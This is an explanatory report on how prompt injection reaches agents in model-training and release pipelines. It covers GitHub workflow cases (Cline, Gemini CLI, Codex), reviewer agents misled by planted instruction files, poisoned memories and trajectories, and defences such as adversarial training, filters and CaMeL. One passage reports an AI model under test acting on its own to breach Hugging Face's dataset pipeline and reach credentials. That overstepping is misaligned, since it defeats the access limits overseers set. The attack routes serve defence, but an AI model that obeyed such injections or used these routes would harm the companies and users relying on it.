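An agent with access to the systems a company uses to build and release its models can also corrupt a model without any planted text being stored. Many software projects now run coding agents inside such systems. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2026 search of GitHub that found about 30,300 automated workflows referring to Anthropic's Claude Code, 2,200 to OpenAI's Codex and 1,600 to Google's Gemini.

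### What the pipeline contains

Companies that train models regularly tend to automate most of the work. The details vary, but a typical pipeline has six parts:

- The code repository holds the programs that prepare data, train models and run the application.
- The dataset registry lists each version of the training data and where to find it.
- The training configuration is a set of files that specify which datasets to use, in what proportions, and settings such as whether to mask prompts.
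- The evaluation stage tests each new model and compares its scores with the minimum for release.
- The model registry stores the weights of finished models and records which version the company has approved.
- The deployment stage puts the approved version into the product.

Build services such as GitHub Actions can connect these parts. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work. A workflow starts when something happens in the repository, such as someone opening an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed code change). It then runs a series of steps with the permissions the maintainers gave it. These steps used to be fixed commands, but in some workflows an agent now reads the issue or pull request and decides what to do. On a public repository, a stranger can write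 that text.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone gets it to use its legitimate permissions to do something they aren't permitted to do themselves. David C considers LLMs "inherently confusable" deputies, so a developer should plan for the worst an outsider could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

The danger depends on both what the agent reads and what it can do. An agent that edits datasets but reads only its own team's files gives outsiders no obvious way to inject instructions. The table shows some risky combinations in a pipeline the travel company might have.

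| Outsiders can write | The agent can also | Component at risk | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public issues | Edit a dataset | Dataset registry | The next model trains on planted examples |
| Pull requests | Approve changes | Code and training configuration | A harmful change gets through review |
| Bug reports | Edit tests or pass marks | Evaluation | A faulty model passes |
| Comments on a model's page | Change which version is approved | Model registry | The company deploys the wrong weights |
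| Public issues | Run commands where release files or credentials are within reach | Deployment | Users receive altered software |
| Public issues | Read all the organisation's private repositories | Evaluation | Secret test questions leak |

Researchers have demonstrated the access described in the last row. *GitLost* (Levi, 2026) reports that an issue on a public repository could make GitHub's own agent reveal the contents of the same organisation's private repositories. The demonstration concerned private repositories in general, but if a company kept its test questions in one, a leak could make later scores misleading even though nobody had changed the evaluation.

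### The unauthorised Cline release

The most serious public case involved Cline, an open-source coding agent. In December 2025 its developers added a workflow in which Claude sorted new issues. Any GitHub user could start the workflow by opening an issue, and Claude could run commands. Its permissions let it read the code and edit issues but not change the code. But the workflow shared a cache, a store of temporary files, with the workflow that published nightly releases. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that this gave an attacker a way to reach the credentials for publishing Cline's software.

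The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026, but Cline didn't act until Khan published it on 9 February. The company removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. However, it deleted the wrong token for npm, a registry developers use to install software packages, and left the exposed one active.

On 17 February someone used that token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. The only changes were a new version number and a script that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate agent harness. The main program was byte-for-byte identical to the previous release. The package was available for about eight hours. Cline audited the releases from the preceding two months and found no other unauthorised versions or unauthorised changes to its source code.

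Cline has since removed the AI workflow, stopped using the cache in workflows that handle publishing credentials, and given up long-lived npm tokens. Its new releases carry a signed record of the source code they came from.

Cline has confirmed the weakness, the exposed token and the unauthorised release, but SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief got the token. Khan tested the injection only on a copy of the repository, according to a statement in the AI Incident Database. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* lists a series of test issues that another user opened and closed on Cline's repository on 31 January, before Khan's findings were public, and attributes them to an attacker. Prompt injection is therefore the most likely explanation for the theft, though it is unproven.

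### Demonstrations on Gemini and Codex

*PromptPwnd* (Daelman, December 2025) describes a similar weakness that the security company Aikido found in the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. The agent that sorted issues had access to keys for Gemini and Google Cloud, and to a GitHub token that could edit issues and pull requests. Using a private copy with test credentials, Aikido showed that injected text could make the agent publish its credentials. Aikido obtained no valid Google credentials and changed none of Google's software. It reports that Google fixed the problem within four days, and that the same kind of weakness affected at least five Fortune 500 companies, which it doesn't name.

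Worty and Madder (2026) report in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* that a prompt injection in a GitHub issue let them gain control of the pipeline that publishes OpenAI's official Codex package, which developers download millions of times a month. Both work for Depi, which sells software for finding such weaknesses.

*Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian security news report, gives a more cautious account. Depi ran commands and extracted tokens in its own test environment, but did not show that it could publish a malicious version. OpenAI's public workflow also ran Codex with tighter restrictions than the setup from which Depi escaped. In June 2026, GitHub limited what workflows started by untrusted users can write to the cache, which Depi's route relied on. The full attack therefore remains unproven against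 OpenAI's actual configuration.

OpenAI nevertheless fixed the workflow by replacing the agent with a call to a model that has no tools for running commands. It paid Depi an initial reward of $1,000. There is no evidence that anyone infected the official package.

### A campaign in which the injection failed

In late February 2026 an automated attacker called HackerBot-Claw searched GitHub for badly configured workflows. Orca Security lists attacks on repositories belonging to Microsoft, Datadog and others. StepSecurity reports that the attacker fully compromised the repository of Trivy, Aqua Security's security scanner. The successful attacks in Orca's timeline used ordinary workflow flaws and didn't depend on a language model following any instructions.

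The attacker also tried prompt injection on a project where Claude Code reviewed pull requests, replacing the file that gave the agent its instructions. Pillar Security reports that Claude Code detected and refused the injected instructions within 82 seconds. After compromising Trivy, the attacker published a malicious editor extension that started developers' coding agents with few restrictions and prompted the agents to collect passwords and keys.

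This suggests that prompt injection is one technique among several, and that it was not the most effective one in this campaign. A company that secured its agents but left the older flaws in its workflows would still have been exposed.

### How common are these weaknesses?

Wang and colleagues built a tool that traces whether text from outsiders can reach an agent's prompt or a later command. They ran it on 13,392 workflows that use AI, and it flagged 519. The researchers themselves judged 496 of these exploitable, 3.7% of all the workflows. They prioritized reporting 187 of the previously unknown cases and received 26 replies from maintainers, who had accepted or fixed 24 cases by the time of writing. Only 21 of the 1,033 reusable AI components they examined offered an explicit way to restrict who could start them.

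In some of the vulnerable workflows, a script acted on the model's answer, so an attack could work even if the model had no powerful tools. Wang and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's issue-sorting workflow, where a script applied whatever labels the model chose. Similarly, a prompt-injected LLM judge could change a dataset it has no permission to edit if a script adds every example the judge approves.

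### Misleading an agent that reviews changes

Isbarov and colleagues tested eleven attacks on live GitHub workflows, using repositories that they deleted after each run. The results depended heavily on where the injected text appeared. Coding agents read a project's instruction file before they start work and treat it as guidance from the owner. In the tested workflows, the agent could load this file from the pull request it was reviewing, so an outsider could supply the agent's instructions.

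Seven of the nine models obeyed injections in the instruction file, while only three obeyed any in the text of an issue or pull request. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted injections in issue and pull request text but obeyed the instruction file in both attacks. Training a model to distrust text from outsiders is not enough if the software around it presents an outsider's file as coming from the owner.

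Some of the attacks were meant only to make the agent miss a fault. In one, the pull request contained a security flaw, and the planted instruction file described such code as outside Claude's scope. Claude didn't mention the flaw, although it had flagged it when the file was absent. All four attacks of this type still succeeded after the agent lost the ability to merge changes, because the review was still wrong. If an agent reviews proposed changes to a dataset or an evaluation, the same kind of attack could let a harmful change through without the agent editing anything.

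The researchers repeated two of the attacks on GitLab, another code-hosting service, and on an agent that reviews pull requests on Hugging Face, where developers share models and datasets. Both attacks worked in all five runs on each platform when delivered through the instruction file. On Hugging Face, an attack that made the agent reveal a token also worked in all five runs when delivered through the pull request's ordinary text. It never worked that way on the other two platforms. The Hugging Face test is the closest published test to a model pipeline, but it didn't alter any dataset or weights. With only five runs, a perfect score is also consistent with a true success rate as low as 57%.

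### Has any case altered training data, an evaluation or a model?

There doesn't appear to be a confirmed public case in which injected text led an agent to alter a training set, an evaluation or a model's weights. The Cline attacker changed an ordinary software package, and the Gemini and Codex findings were demonstrations.

Free Press Journal's *Explained* (2026) reports that in a July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, an AI agent exploited flaws in the company's dataset pipeline to reach internal credentials. According to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack* (2026), the agent was an OpenAI model under test that acted on its own, so this was not a prompt injection. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes how the agent got in by two routes and then moved through internal systems. The breach shows that a weakness in dataset processing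 can expose much more than the datasets.

The software cases are most informative about attacks on training code, configuration files and evaluation scripts, because companies often keep these in the same kind of repository as other software. An agent with permission to edit an install script may well have permission to edit the pass mark for a model evaluation, and an injection that can cause one change could plausibly cause the other.

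The inference is weaker for large datasets and weights. Companies usually keep these in separate storage with separate credentials, which an agent that sorts bug reports doesn't need. An altered package can run as soon as someone installs it, but an altered dataset has no effect until the next training run, and the resulting model still has to pass evaluation. Souly and colleagues found, though, that an attacker doesn't need to plant a large number of examples.

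Success rates from software projects are an even poorer guide, because small details of a platform can decide whether an attack works. Isbarov and colleagues compared three simulated security tests with their live results on GitHub, which included 14 successful attacks. The best simulation missed ten of them and the other two missed all 14. Since simulations can be that wrong about GitHub, GitHub results are unlikely to give accurate rates for a company's private training system.

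The lack of confirmed cases is also weaker evidence of safety than it would be for ordinary software. Cline could compare the suspicious package with the previous release and find the exact change. A company that keeps signed copies of its datasets could do the same for its data, but comparing the weights of two models wouldn't show which training example caused the difference. Most training pipelines are also private, so outside researchers can't inspect them as Khan and Aikido inspected public repositories.

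## What do data security controls cover, and what do they miss?

A signed copy of a dataset can reveal tampering, but most routes from prompt injection to contaminated training data don't require altering saved data. For example, a stranger posts a comment, a user submits a rating or an agent writes a bad training example, and the application stores it in the normal way.

### What each control establishes

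Access control limits who can add to a store or change its contents. An integrity check shows whether the contents have changed, usually by means of a cryptographic hash, a short code that software computes from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a different code. A digital signature also shows who vouched for the file. The signer uses a secret key k to compute a signature s from the hash of the data D, and anyone with the matching public key K can check it:

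$$s = \text{Sign}_k(H(D)), \qquad \text{Verify}_K(H(D), s) = \text{true}$$

If the signature check succeeds, somebody with the secret key signed exactly this data. The data can be any text, so a valid signature is no evidence that the text is correct.

Versioning keeps earlier states of a dataset. Provenance is a record of where a data item came from, who could write to it and what changes they made. A bill of materials lists the datasets, models and software that went into a system. OWASP recommends a machine-learning bill of materials in its 2025 entry on data poisoning, to track where data came from and how developers transformed it.

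| Control | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | The writer had permission | Whether somebody misled the writer |
| Hash | The data is the same as when somebody computed the hash | Whether the data was sound at that time |
| Digital signature | The holder of a particular key signed this exact data | Whether they should have |
| Versioning | What changed between two dates | Whether the change was harmful |
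| Provenance record | Where an item came from and what happened to it | The influence of anything missing from the record |
| Bill of materials | Which datasets and models a system contains | Whether any of them is contaminated |

The US National Security Agency wrote detailed advice on these controls, *AI Data Security* (2025), with other agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends signing the original data and having each person who revises it sign the revision. This applies to preference data as well as training text. The company should keep the history in a ledger that nobody can edit, and stop a training run if the database fails its certificate check.

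These measures work well against tampering. Hashes stop split-view poisoning. Signatures would expose dataset edits by an agent that lacked the signing key. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) extends the protection to training settings, such as a mixture of 80% high-confidence sources, 15% trusted news and 5% forums. If the company keeps a cryptographic record of those shares, an agent can't raise the forum share unnoticed.

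Ordinary web pages are harder to protect because there is no approved original to compare them with. The NSA suggests trusting an item only if it appears on many different websites. That would stop an attacker with one site, but Graf and colleagues modelled an attacker who posts on many sites automatically. That attacker's repeated comments could look like agreement between sites.

Two other parts of the guidance are poorly suited to stopping or detecting backdoors. One recommends adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned samples when there are few of them, but dilution did little to stop the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted. The other treats an abrupt change in performance as a sign of an attack, and a gradual decline as a sign that real-world conditions have changed since the training data was collected. A backdoored model may show neither, as with Boisvert and colleagues'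 τ-Bench student model.

### A valid signature on a bad example

Suppose the travel company has a refund agent whose trajectories it uses for fine-tuning. The agent has its own signing key and permission to add to the dataset. It opens the customer's ticket, follows the instruction planted there and approves a refund without the usual checks. The application records every step accurately, signs the trajectory with the agent's key and stores it.

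Before the next training run, software checks the record's hash and signature and confirms that the agent had permission to write it. Every check correctly passes, because nobody forged or altered the record. But the company shouldn't trust its content as a training example, because the customer in effect chose what the agent did. A student model trained on it would learn to approve such refunds.

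Boisvert and colleagues' environment-poisoning experiment had the same structure. The developer's own teacher model wrote the 200 contaminated τ-Bench trajectories, so a rule that accepted only signed work from that teacher would have accepted all of them. A signature could likewise be used to verify which account gave a thumbs-up, but not whether the rating was sincere.

The NSA acknowledges this limit for content credentials, which are signed details of a file's origin and edits. These details alone don't show whether the content is "true", so the NSA also recommends fact-checking and comparing sources. These checks help with a false claim about refund policy, but the trajectory may contain no false claim, because the agent did approve the refund.

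A user's approval can be equally misleading. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes MemoryTrap, a flaw that Cisco found in Claude Code. After a developer copied a code repository, Claude Code suggested installing missing packages. When the developer approved, malicious content spread from the project into the agent's memory and the settings it used for every project. It also reached the system prompt and could influence the agent after a restart. An access log would have recorded an authorised agent doing something its user had allowed. Anthropic closed the route into the system prompt by no longer placing user memories there.

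Signing the refund trajectory is still worthwhile. If the company later suspects the ticket, an investigator can rely on the log as an accurate account of what the agent read and did.

### What provenance would have to record

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a manifest that lists each data source with its version, origin, hash, size and preprocessing. The manifest should also cover fine-tuning and validation data. These fields suit a downloaded dataset, whose origin is a website or supplier. For a generated trajectory, the obvious origin to enter is the agent, so the manifest would omit the customer who influenced the trajectory.

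| Field | Typical entry | Entry that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Refund agent | Refund agent, with its model version and system message |
| Sources the model read | None | Refund policy, staff request, customer's ticket |
| Who could write to those sources | None | Policy team, support staff, any customer |
| Memory notes and skills in the prompt | None | Each one, linked to its own record |
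| Changes | Removal of card numbers | The same, plus any rewriting by a model |
| Approval | Passed the filter | Which person or judge approved it, and what they saw |

The application's software should fill in this record. If the model listed its own sources, an injection could tell it to leave one out.

A company could also use the record to decide how far to trust an item. David C quotes a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. A similar rule could apply to what the model writes. If T(x) is the company's level of trust in a source x, then an output y that the model wrote after reading sources x₁ to xₙ would get

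$$T(y) = \min\{T(x_1), T(x_2), \ldots, T(x_n)\}$$

Suppose the company gives its own policy a 3, a request from staff a 2 and a customer's ticket a 1. The refund trajectory then gets a 1, even though an authorised agent wrote it. So do a memory note based on that trajectory and a skill that another model extracts from 30 such trajectories. Without the rule, each of these derived artefacts would look more official than the last.

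Companies already label data by how confidential it is, and the NSA advises giving an AI system's output the same classification as its input, so a summary of a confidential file stays confidential. Labels for how trustworthy data is could carry over to outputs in the same way. An output drawn from several sources would get the lowest trust level among them, whereas for confidentiality it gets the highest.

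The rule has a serious practical drawback in a support system, where nearly everything would get a 1 because nearly every useful trajectory involves a customer's message. The problem is at least as bad for a web agent. Few of Boisvert and colleagues' WebArena samples were contaminated, but a developer who rejected every trajectory containing outside text would have nothing left to train on. The company would need a way to raise an item's level, such as having someone check the reply against the refund policy, and it should record that decision.

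A list of specific sources is therefore more useful than a single score. If a page turns out to contain an injection, the company can find every item a model wrote after reading that page. The search would also return items the injection didn't affect, since an agent can read an instruction and ignore it.

Such a record could also help where filters fail, as they did in *Phantom Transfer*. A record of the teacher's prompt would identify every answer the teacher wrote under a hidden instruction, even if the answer looked harmless.

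### Attacks that wait in storage

Web developers have long dealt with harmful input that a site saves first and acts on later. In stored cross-site scripting, an attacker posts a comment containing code on a site that doesn't handle comments safely. The site saves the comment as text, and when another visitor opens the page, their browser runs the code as though it belonged to the site.

Second-order SQL injection works similarly. An attacker registers a user name that contains part of a database command, and the registration form stores it safely as a name. Later, a different program reads the name, treats it as safe because it came from the company's own database, and puts it into a new command. The database then runs the attacker's part too.

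Similarly, the support ticket sits harmlessly in a log until a model summarises that week's cases. In all three examples, storing the text doesn't make it safer, so the program that uses it has to treat it as untrusted.

*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) matches the risks on OWASP's 2025 list to entries in CWE, MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses. It links prompt injection to several weaknesses, including cross-site scripting and SQL injection, and data poisoning to failures to verify authenticity and signatures. The data poisoning match suits a dataset that somebody has tampered with, but not the refund trajectory, whose signature is valid.

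The comparison with web attacks is least helpful for finding a remedy. A website can convert special characters in a comment so that the browser displays any code instead of running it. A parameterised query likewise makes a database treat input as data. Both remedies work whatever the attacker writes, and the program can still use the text. David C argued in December 2025 that prompt injection has no equivalent remedy. Marking untrusted text or training the model to distrust it lowers the risk but doesn't separate data from instructions. Blocking known phrases is weaker still, because an attacker can keep rewording the instruction.

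An LLM application can also change text when it stores it. A database normally returns the user name exactly as the form saved it, so the program that reads it can identify which characters came from the user. But an assistant may save the ticket as a note in its own words, and a skill generator may merge it with 29 other cases. The customer's text is then no longer separate, so a program can't mark it as the customer's.

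Even a perfect boundary between data and instructions would not block false statements, because a parameterised query stores a false refund policy just as it stores a true one.

According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and became rare only after a decade of breaches had led to safer defaults. Developers are now adding LLMs to most kinds of application, and he fears a similar wave of breaches if they don't design for prompt injection. Because prompt injection has no complete fix, he advises using ordinary software to limit what the model can do when an attack succeeds.

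### How the frameworks divide the problem

Companies often plan their security work around published lists of risks. OWASP's 2025 list for LLM applications has separate entries for prompt injection (LLM01) and data and model poisoning (LLM04). OWASP (2025) added a list for agents that December, with entries ASI01 to ASI10. The routes from injection to contamination fit these entries roughly as follows.

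| Route | Closest entries for LLM applications (2025) | Closest entries for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Planted web text enters pretraining | LLM04 Data and model poisoning | None |
| An injected agent writes training examples | LLM01 Prompt injection, then LLM04 | ASI01 Agent goal hijack |
| Somebody skews ratings or a judge's scores | LLM04, plus LLM01 if the judge reads an injection | None |
| An application retrieves a planted document | LLM08 Vector and embedding weaknesses, often with LLM01 | ASI06 Memory and context poisoning |
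| An agent saves a false memory or skill | LLM01 | ASI06 |
| An injected agent changes the pipeline | LLM01, LLM03 Supply chain, LLM06 Excessive agency | ASI01, ASI02 Tool misuse, ASI04 Agentic supply chain |

Several attack routes begin under OWASP's prompt injection entry and end under its poisoning entry. Two of the five attack scenarios in the 2025 poisoning entry mention prompt injection as a way to insert misleading data or bias a model's output, and the 2023 version also connected the two. But in the 2025 entry's ten mitigations, OWASP never specifically asks developers to record what a model had read when it produced a training example.

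The connection is clearest in ASI06, which builds on the 2025 entries for prompt injection, poisoning and vector weaknesses, according to PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06*. The entry covers planted content that a system summarises into memory and small false additions that gradually change an agent's stored information. But it deals with memory and context, so content that passes from an agent's log into a model's weights still falls mainly under LLM04.

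Another OWASP guide, *Development-time threats*, covers part of that step. It notes that if a company continually trains a model on data from its live application, some of the training data sits in that application and needs protection there. The travel company's ticket log therefore holds training data even before anyone copies the tickets into a dataset.

MITRE's ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, took a similar step in October 2025, when it worked with the security company Zenity to add 14 techniques and sub-techniques for AI agents. These include "AI Agent Context Poisoning" and a sub-technique for memory. The definition of context poisoning covers persistent changes to an agent's behaviour, so it includes injections that outlast their session. ATLAS lists training data poisoning as a separate technique.

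MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) also introduced three levels of evidence. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a realistic test and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. PromptRiskDB's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, a third-party copy of the ATLAS entry, rates the technique "demonstrated". It may qualify as "realized" if any of the companies' attempts that Microsoft found in email traffic worked.

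Government guidance separates poisoning and prompt injection the most. The NSA and its partners discuss poisoning at length and advise companies to protect user feedback as carefully as other training data, but never mention prompt injection. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2025 taxonomy of machine learning attacks, AI 100-2, covers both, but places poisoning in the training stage and indirect prompt injection in the deployment stage.

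Researchers often make the same division. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) excludes attacks that work only through prompts or retrieved text and leave the weights unchanged. That is a sensible limit for a survey of fine-tuning, but the refund trajectory starts outside it and later falls within it. The survey also found that defences designed for one phase of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another.

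Dividing security work between teams can leave a gap. An application team might test whether a support ticket can trigger a refund, while a data team checks that the training log has a valid signature. Unless the company assigns the job to one of them, neither will check whether the model's replies in that log followed instructions injected through the tickets.

### Changes in 2026

OWASP published a new list for LLM applications in August 2026. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the prompt injection entry now covers injections that persist in memory. Poisoning remains a separate entry and now includes the subversion of fine-tuning.

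The numbering has also changed. Prompt injection is still first, but excessive agency has risen from sixth to third, supply chain has moved from third to fourth, and poisoning from fourth to fifth. A company policy that cites "LLM04" therefore needs to give the year, because the label meant poisoning in 2025 and means supply chain in 2026.

An appendix to the new list links its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including MITRE ATLAS and NIST's AI 600-1, a guide to managing generative AI risks. It does not link them to AI 100-2, the taxonomy of attacks. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) followed in September and links 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks. It can help a company find controls for injection and for poisoning, but the company must also examine how one could lead to the other in its own system.

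OWASP (2026) also took over the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to help companies enforce limits on agents while they run. These limits could stop an injected agent from writing to a dataset, which a signature can't do.

For the first time, OWASP compared its community's votes with records of real incidents. According to Invicti, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The votes counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. Prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten if the ranking had been based on the incidents alone.

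OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", meaning that companies work hard to prevent prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach the databases. That may be part of the explanation, but poor detection would also lower the count. Public vulnerability databases mostly describe flaws in particular products. A company that trained a model on a reply that followed an injected instruction might notice only that the new model approves too many refunds, and would have no reason to report a prompt injection.

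## What keeps an injected instruction from being obeyed, stored or learned?

A company can make its model less likely to obey an injected instruction, limit what the model can do if it obeys, and control what the application stores afterwards. In the travel company's case, the model might ignore the sentence in the refund ticket, other software might block the refund, or a rule might keep the ticket and the reply out of memory and training data.

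### Training a model to resist

A developer can put injections into training tasks and reward the model for ignoring them. If the set of attacks is fixed, the model may learn to recognise only those attacks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a second model to keep producing new attacks.

In each task, GPT-Red can change only material that an outsider could plausibly control, such as one search result or the body of an email. It earns a reward if its injection works, for example by making the defending model leak simulated private data. The defending model must both resist the injection and complete the user's task to earn its reward, because otherwise it could succeed by refusing all work. The two train together, so each faces a stronger opponent as training goes on.

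Since GPT-5.2, OpenAI has trained its models on attacks from GPT-Red or its predecessors. Training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. Few other companies could afford to repeat that, but they can benefit by using the models trained on these attacks.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 also report results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company that collects successful attacks from public competitions. The table shows these alongside results from harder and easier tests.

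| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | Human-written attacks from a 2025 competition | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 | New attacks by GPT-Red, in scenarios it had not trained on | below 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, then GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection | 3.77%, then 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, then GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark, up to 15 attempts | 27.0%, then 8.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan benchmark, up to 15 attempts | 1.0% |
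| Claude Fable 5.1 | Adaptive attacker on coding tasks | 56.87% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 with input probes | The same attacker | 12.80% |

The Gray Swan rows are only roughly comparable because the two companies ran slightly different sets of attacks with different safeguards switched on. None of these figures measures the chance of a breach in a real product, a point TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes about OpenAI's tests.

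The 56.87% comes from a deliberately harsh test. Gray Swan trained its attacking software on the same 40 scenarios used in the test and gave it 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually have neither advantage. But a weaker version of this software succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in only 2.68% of attempts, compared with 90.93% for the stronger version. Adaptive testing, in which attackers revise methods that fail, has shown many defences to be weaker than earlier claimed.

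Human testers can also miss many attacks. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found a working attack on the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. GPT-Red also got an AI agent running a real vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut a price, order an expensive item and cancel another customer's order.

In the harsh coding test, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded only after a separate safeguard had passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic uses that safeguard to prevent misuse of the model for hacking. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. A company should therefore test its whole product, since a good result for the main model may not apply to whichever model answers.

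A cheaper option for companies that run their own small models is to train them to list every instruction in their input and check each against the system message before answering. *Know Thy Enemy* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to do this. The models resisted 92.5% of attempts to change their behaviour, 98.0% of attempts to extract private information and 90.9% of attempts to produce harmful output. The quality of their ordinary answers didn't fall, but writing out the analysis makes every answer longer. The researchers used seven established kinds of attack, so an attacker like GPT-Red might succeed more often.

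### What resistance does for stored data

Training models to resist injected instructions helps on every route that depends on a model obeying them: generated trajectories, AI judges, instructions in retrieved documents and agents in a pipeline. If a teacher model obeyed injections at GPT-6 Astra's rate of 0.21%, an attacker would need about 48,000 encounters with it to get 100 compromised trajectories, compared with 2,500 at a rate of 4%.

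It does nothing about a dishonest thumbs-up or a false claim in a crawled comment, because those attacks don't require a model to obey anything. It may also do little to keep an instruction out of memory. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller version of GPT-5.6, failed only 2.94% of OpenAI's indirect injection tests, according to TechRepublic. Yet most of the memory systems that Yang and colleagues tested with that model saved the planted instruction almost every time. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, but still saved nearly all the false preferences that Pulipaka and colleagues planted. A memory system may save an instruction just because it was part of the session, even if the agent ignored it.

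### Filtering what the model reads

A company that can't retrain its model can remove injections from the text before the model reads it. Wang, Chen and colleagues trained a small model to do this in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025). The filter reads the user's request along with the outside text, which helps it tell an attack from a harmless to-do list in an email. On average across three benchmarks, it cut the attack success rate from over 40% to about 2%, and the protected models' usefulness fell by about 1%. The researchers didn't test attacks that software had optimised to beat a defence, and they note that the most advanced of these can break every existing defence.

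Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025), in *CommandSans*, took a simpler approach and removed every instruction addressed to an AI, malicious or not. Their filter only labels whether each token belongs to such an instruction. It can't follow instructions, which makes it harder to attack. They used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, to compare it with a detector that blocks the whole text when it suspects an injection. The table gives results for the stronger of their two versions, with task success measured in runs without an attack.

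| Defence | Attacks succeeding, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Attacks succeeding, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Tasks completed, Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.67% | 69.07% | 4.95% | 88.66% |
| Blocking detector | 0% | 7.22% | 0% | 8.25% |
| CommandSans | 3.48% | 77.32% | 0.74% | 84.54% |

The detector blocked every attack, but it also blocked nearly all of the agents' legitimate work. CommandSans missed a few attacks but still let the agents do their jobs.

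Removing all instructions could still hinder a coding agent, which may need to follow a project's setup guide. The filter also changes only the copy the model reads. If the travel company saves the original ticket in its log, the model that writes the weekly summary can still read the planted sentence. The company would have to filter the ticket again each time a model reads it, or pass on only the cleaned copy and keep the original for investigators.

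As with retrieved documents, a filter of this kind also leaves false statements in place.

### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, limits the damage from injections that fool a model. One model sees only the user's trusted request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the outside text but can't use any tools. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks that origin against the company's rules before using a tool.

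Suppose a member of the travel company's staff asks the assistant to find the booking in a ticket and refund the price paid.

1. The planning model, which hasn't seen the ticket, writes a program that opens it, extracts the booking number, looks up the price and issues the refund.
2. The reading model extracts the booking number from the ticket.
3. The interpreter labels that number as coming from a customer.
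4. Before paying, the interpreter checks the company's rules. These might let a customer's text identify a booking but not set the amount or the bank account.

If the ticket also contains an instruction to send out other customers' addresses, the program won't carry it out, because it has no step for doing so and the reading model can't add one. Rewording the instruction doesn't help the attacker, since the protection works without recognising the attack. It does need sound rules and a correct interpreter. The injection could still make the reading model return somebody else's booking number, and only a suitable rule would catch that.

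The drawback is that the agent completes fewer tasks. Das and colleagues put CaMeL's rate of secure task completion at 67% to 77%. Garby and Gordon (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves its success on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Wang and colleagues explain that designs like this work poorly when the agent's next step is supposed to depend on outside data. For example, a planner that can't read a customer's support ticket can do little with a request to "sort out whatever this customer needs".

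Some of this loss may be avoidable. Garby and Gordon built a system that also labels every value with its source, and checked its security proofs by computer. With enforcement always on, it completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Banking tasks are fairly structured, though, so the result may not carry over to open-ended work.

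Anthropic's auto mode requires less redesign. It checks incoming text for injections and uses a classifier to block dangerous actions. In 110 browser scenarios, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 2.64% of attempts without safeguards and in none with auto mode. The attacks came from earlier tests on Claude Opus 4.7, so nobody had adapted them to auto mode. A classifier also can't guarantee that it will block every dangerous action.

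Limits on actions are most useful against an agent that might alter a pipeline, where the possible damage depends on the agent's permissions.

### Permitted actions can store false statements

Now suppose the member of staff asks the assistant to summarise the ticket and save the summary to the customer's file. The reading model falsely writes that the company has already approved the refund. Saving the summary is part of the plan, and the file is the right place for it, so every check passes. The interpreter can label the summary as based on a customer's text, but it can't check whether the summary is true. If a later program ignores the label, the false statement looks like part of the company's own records.

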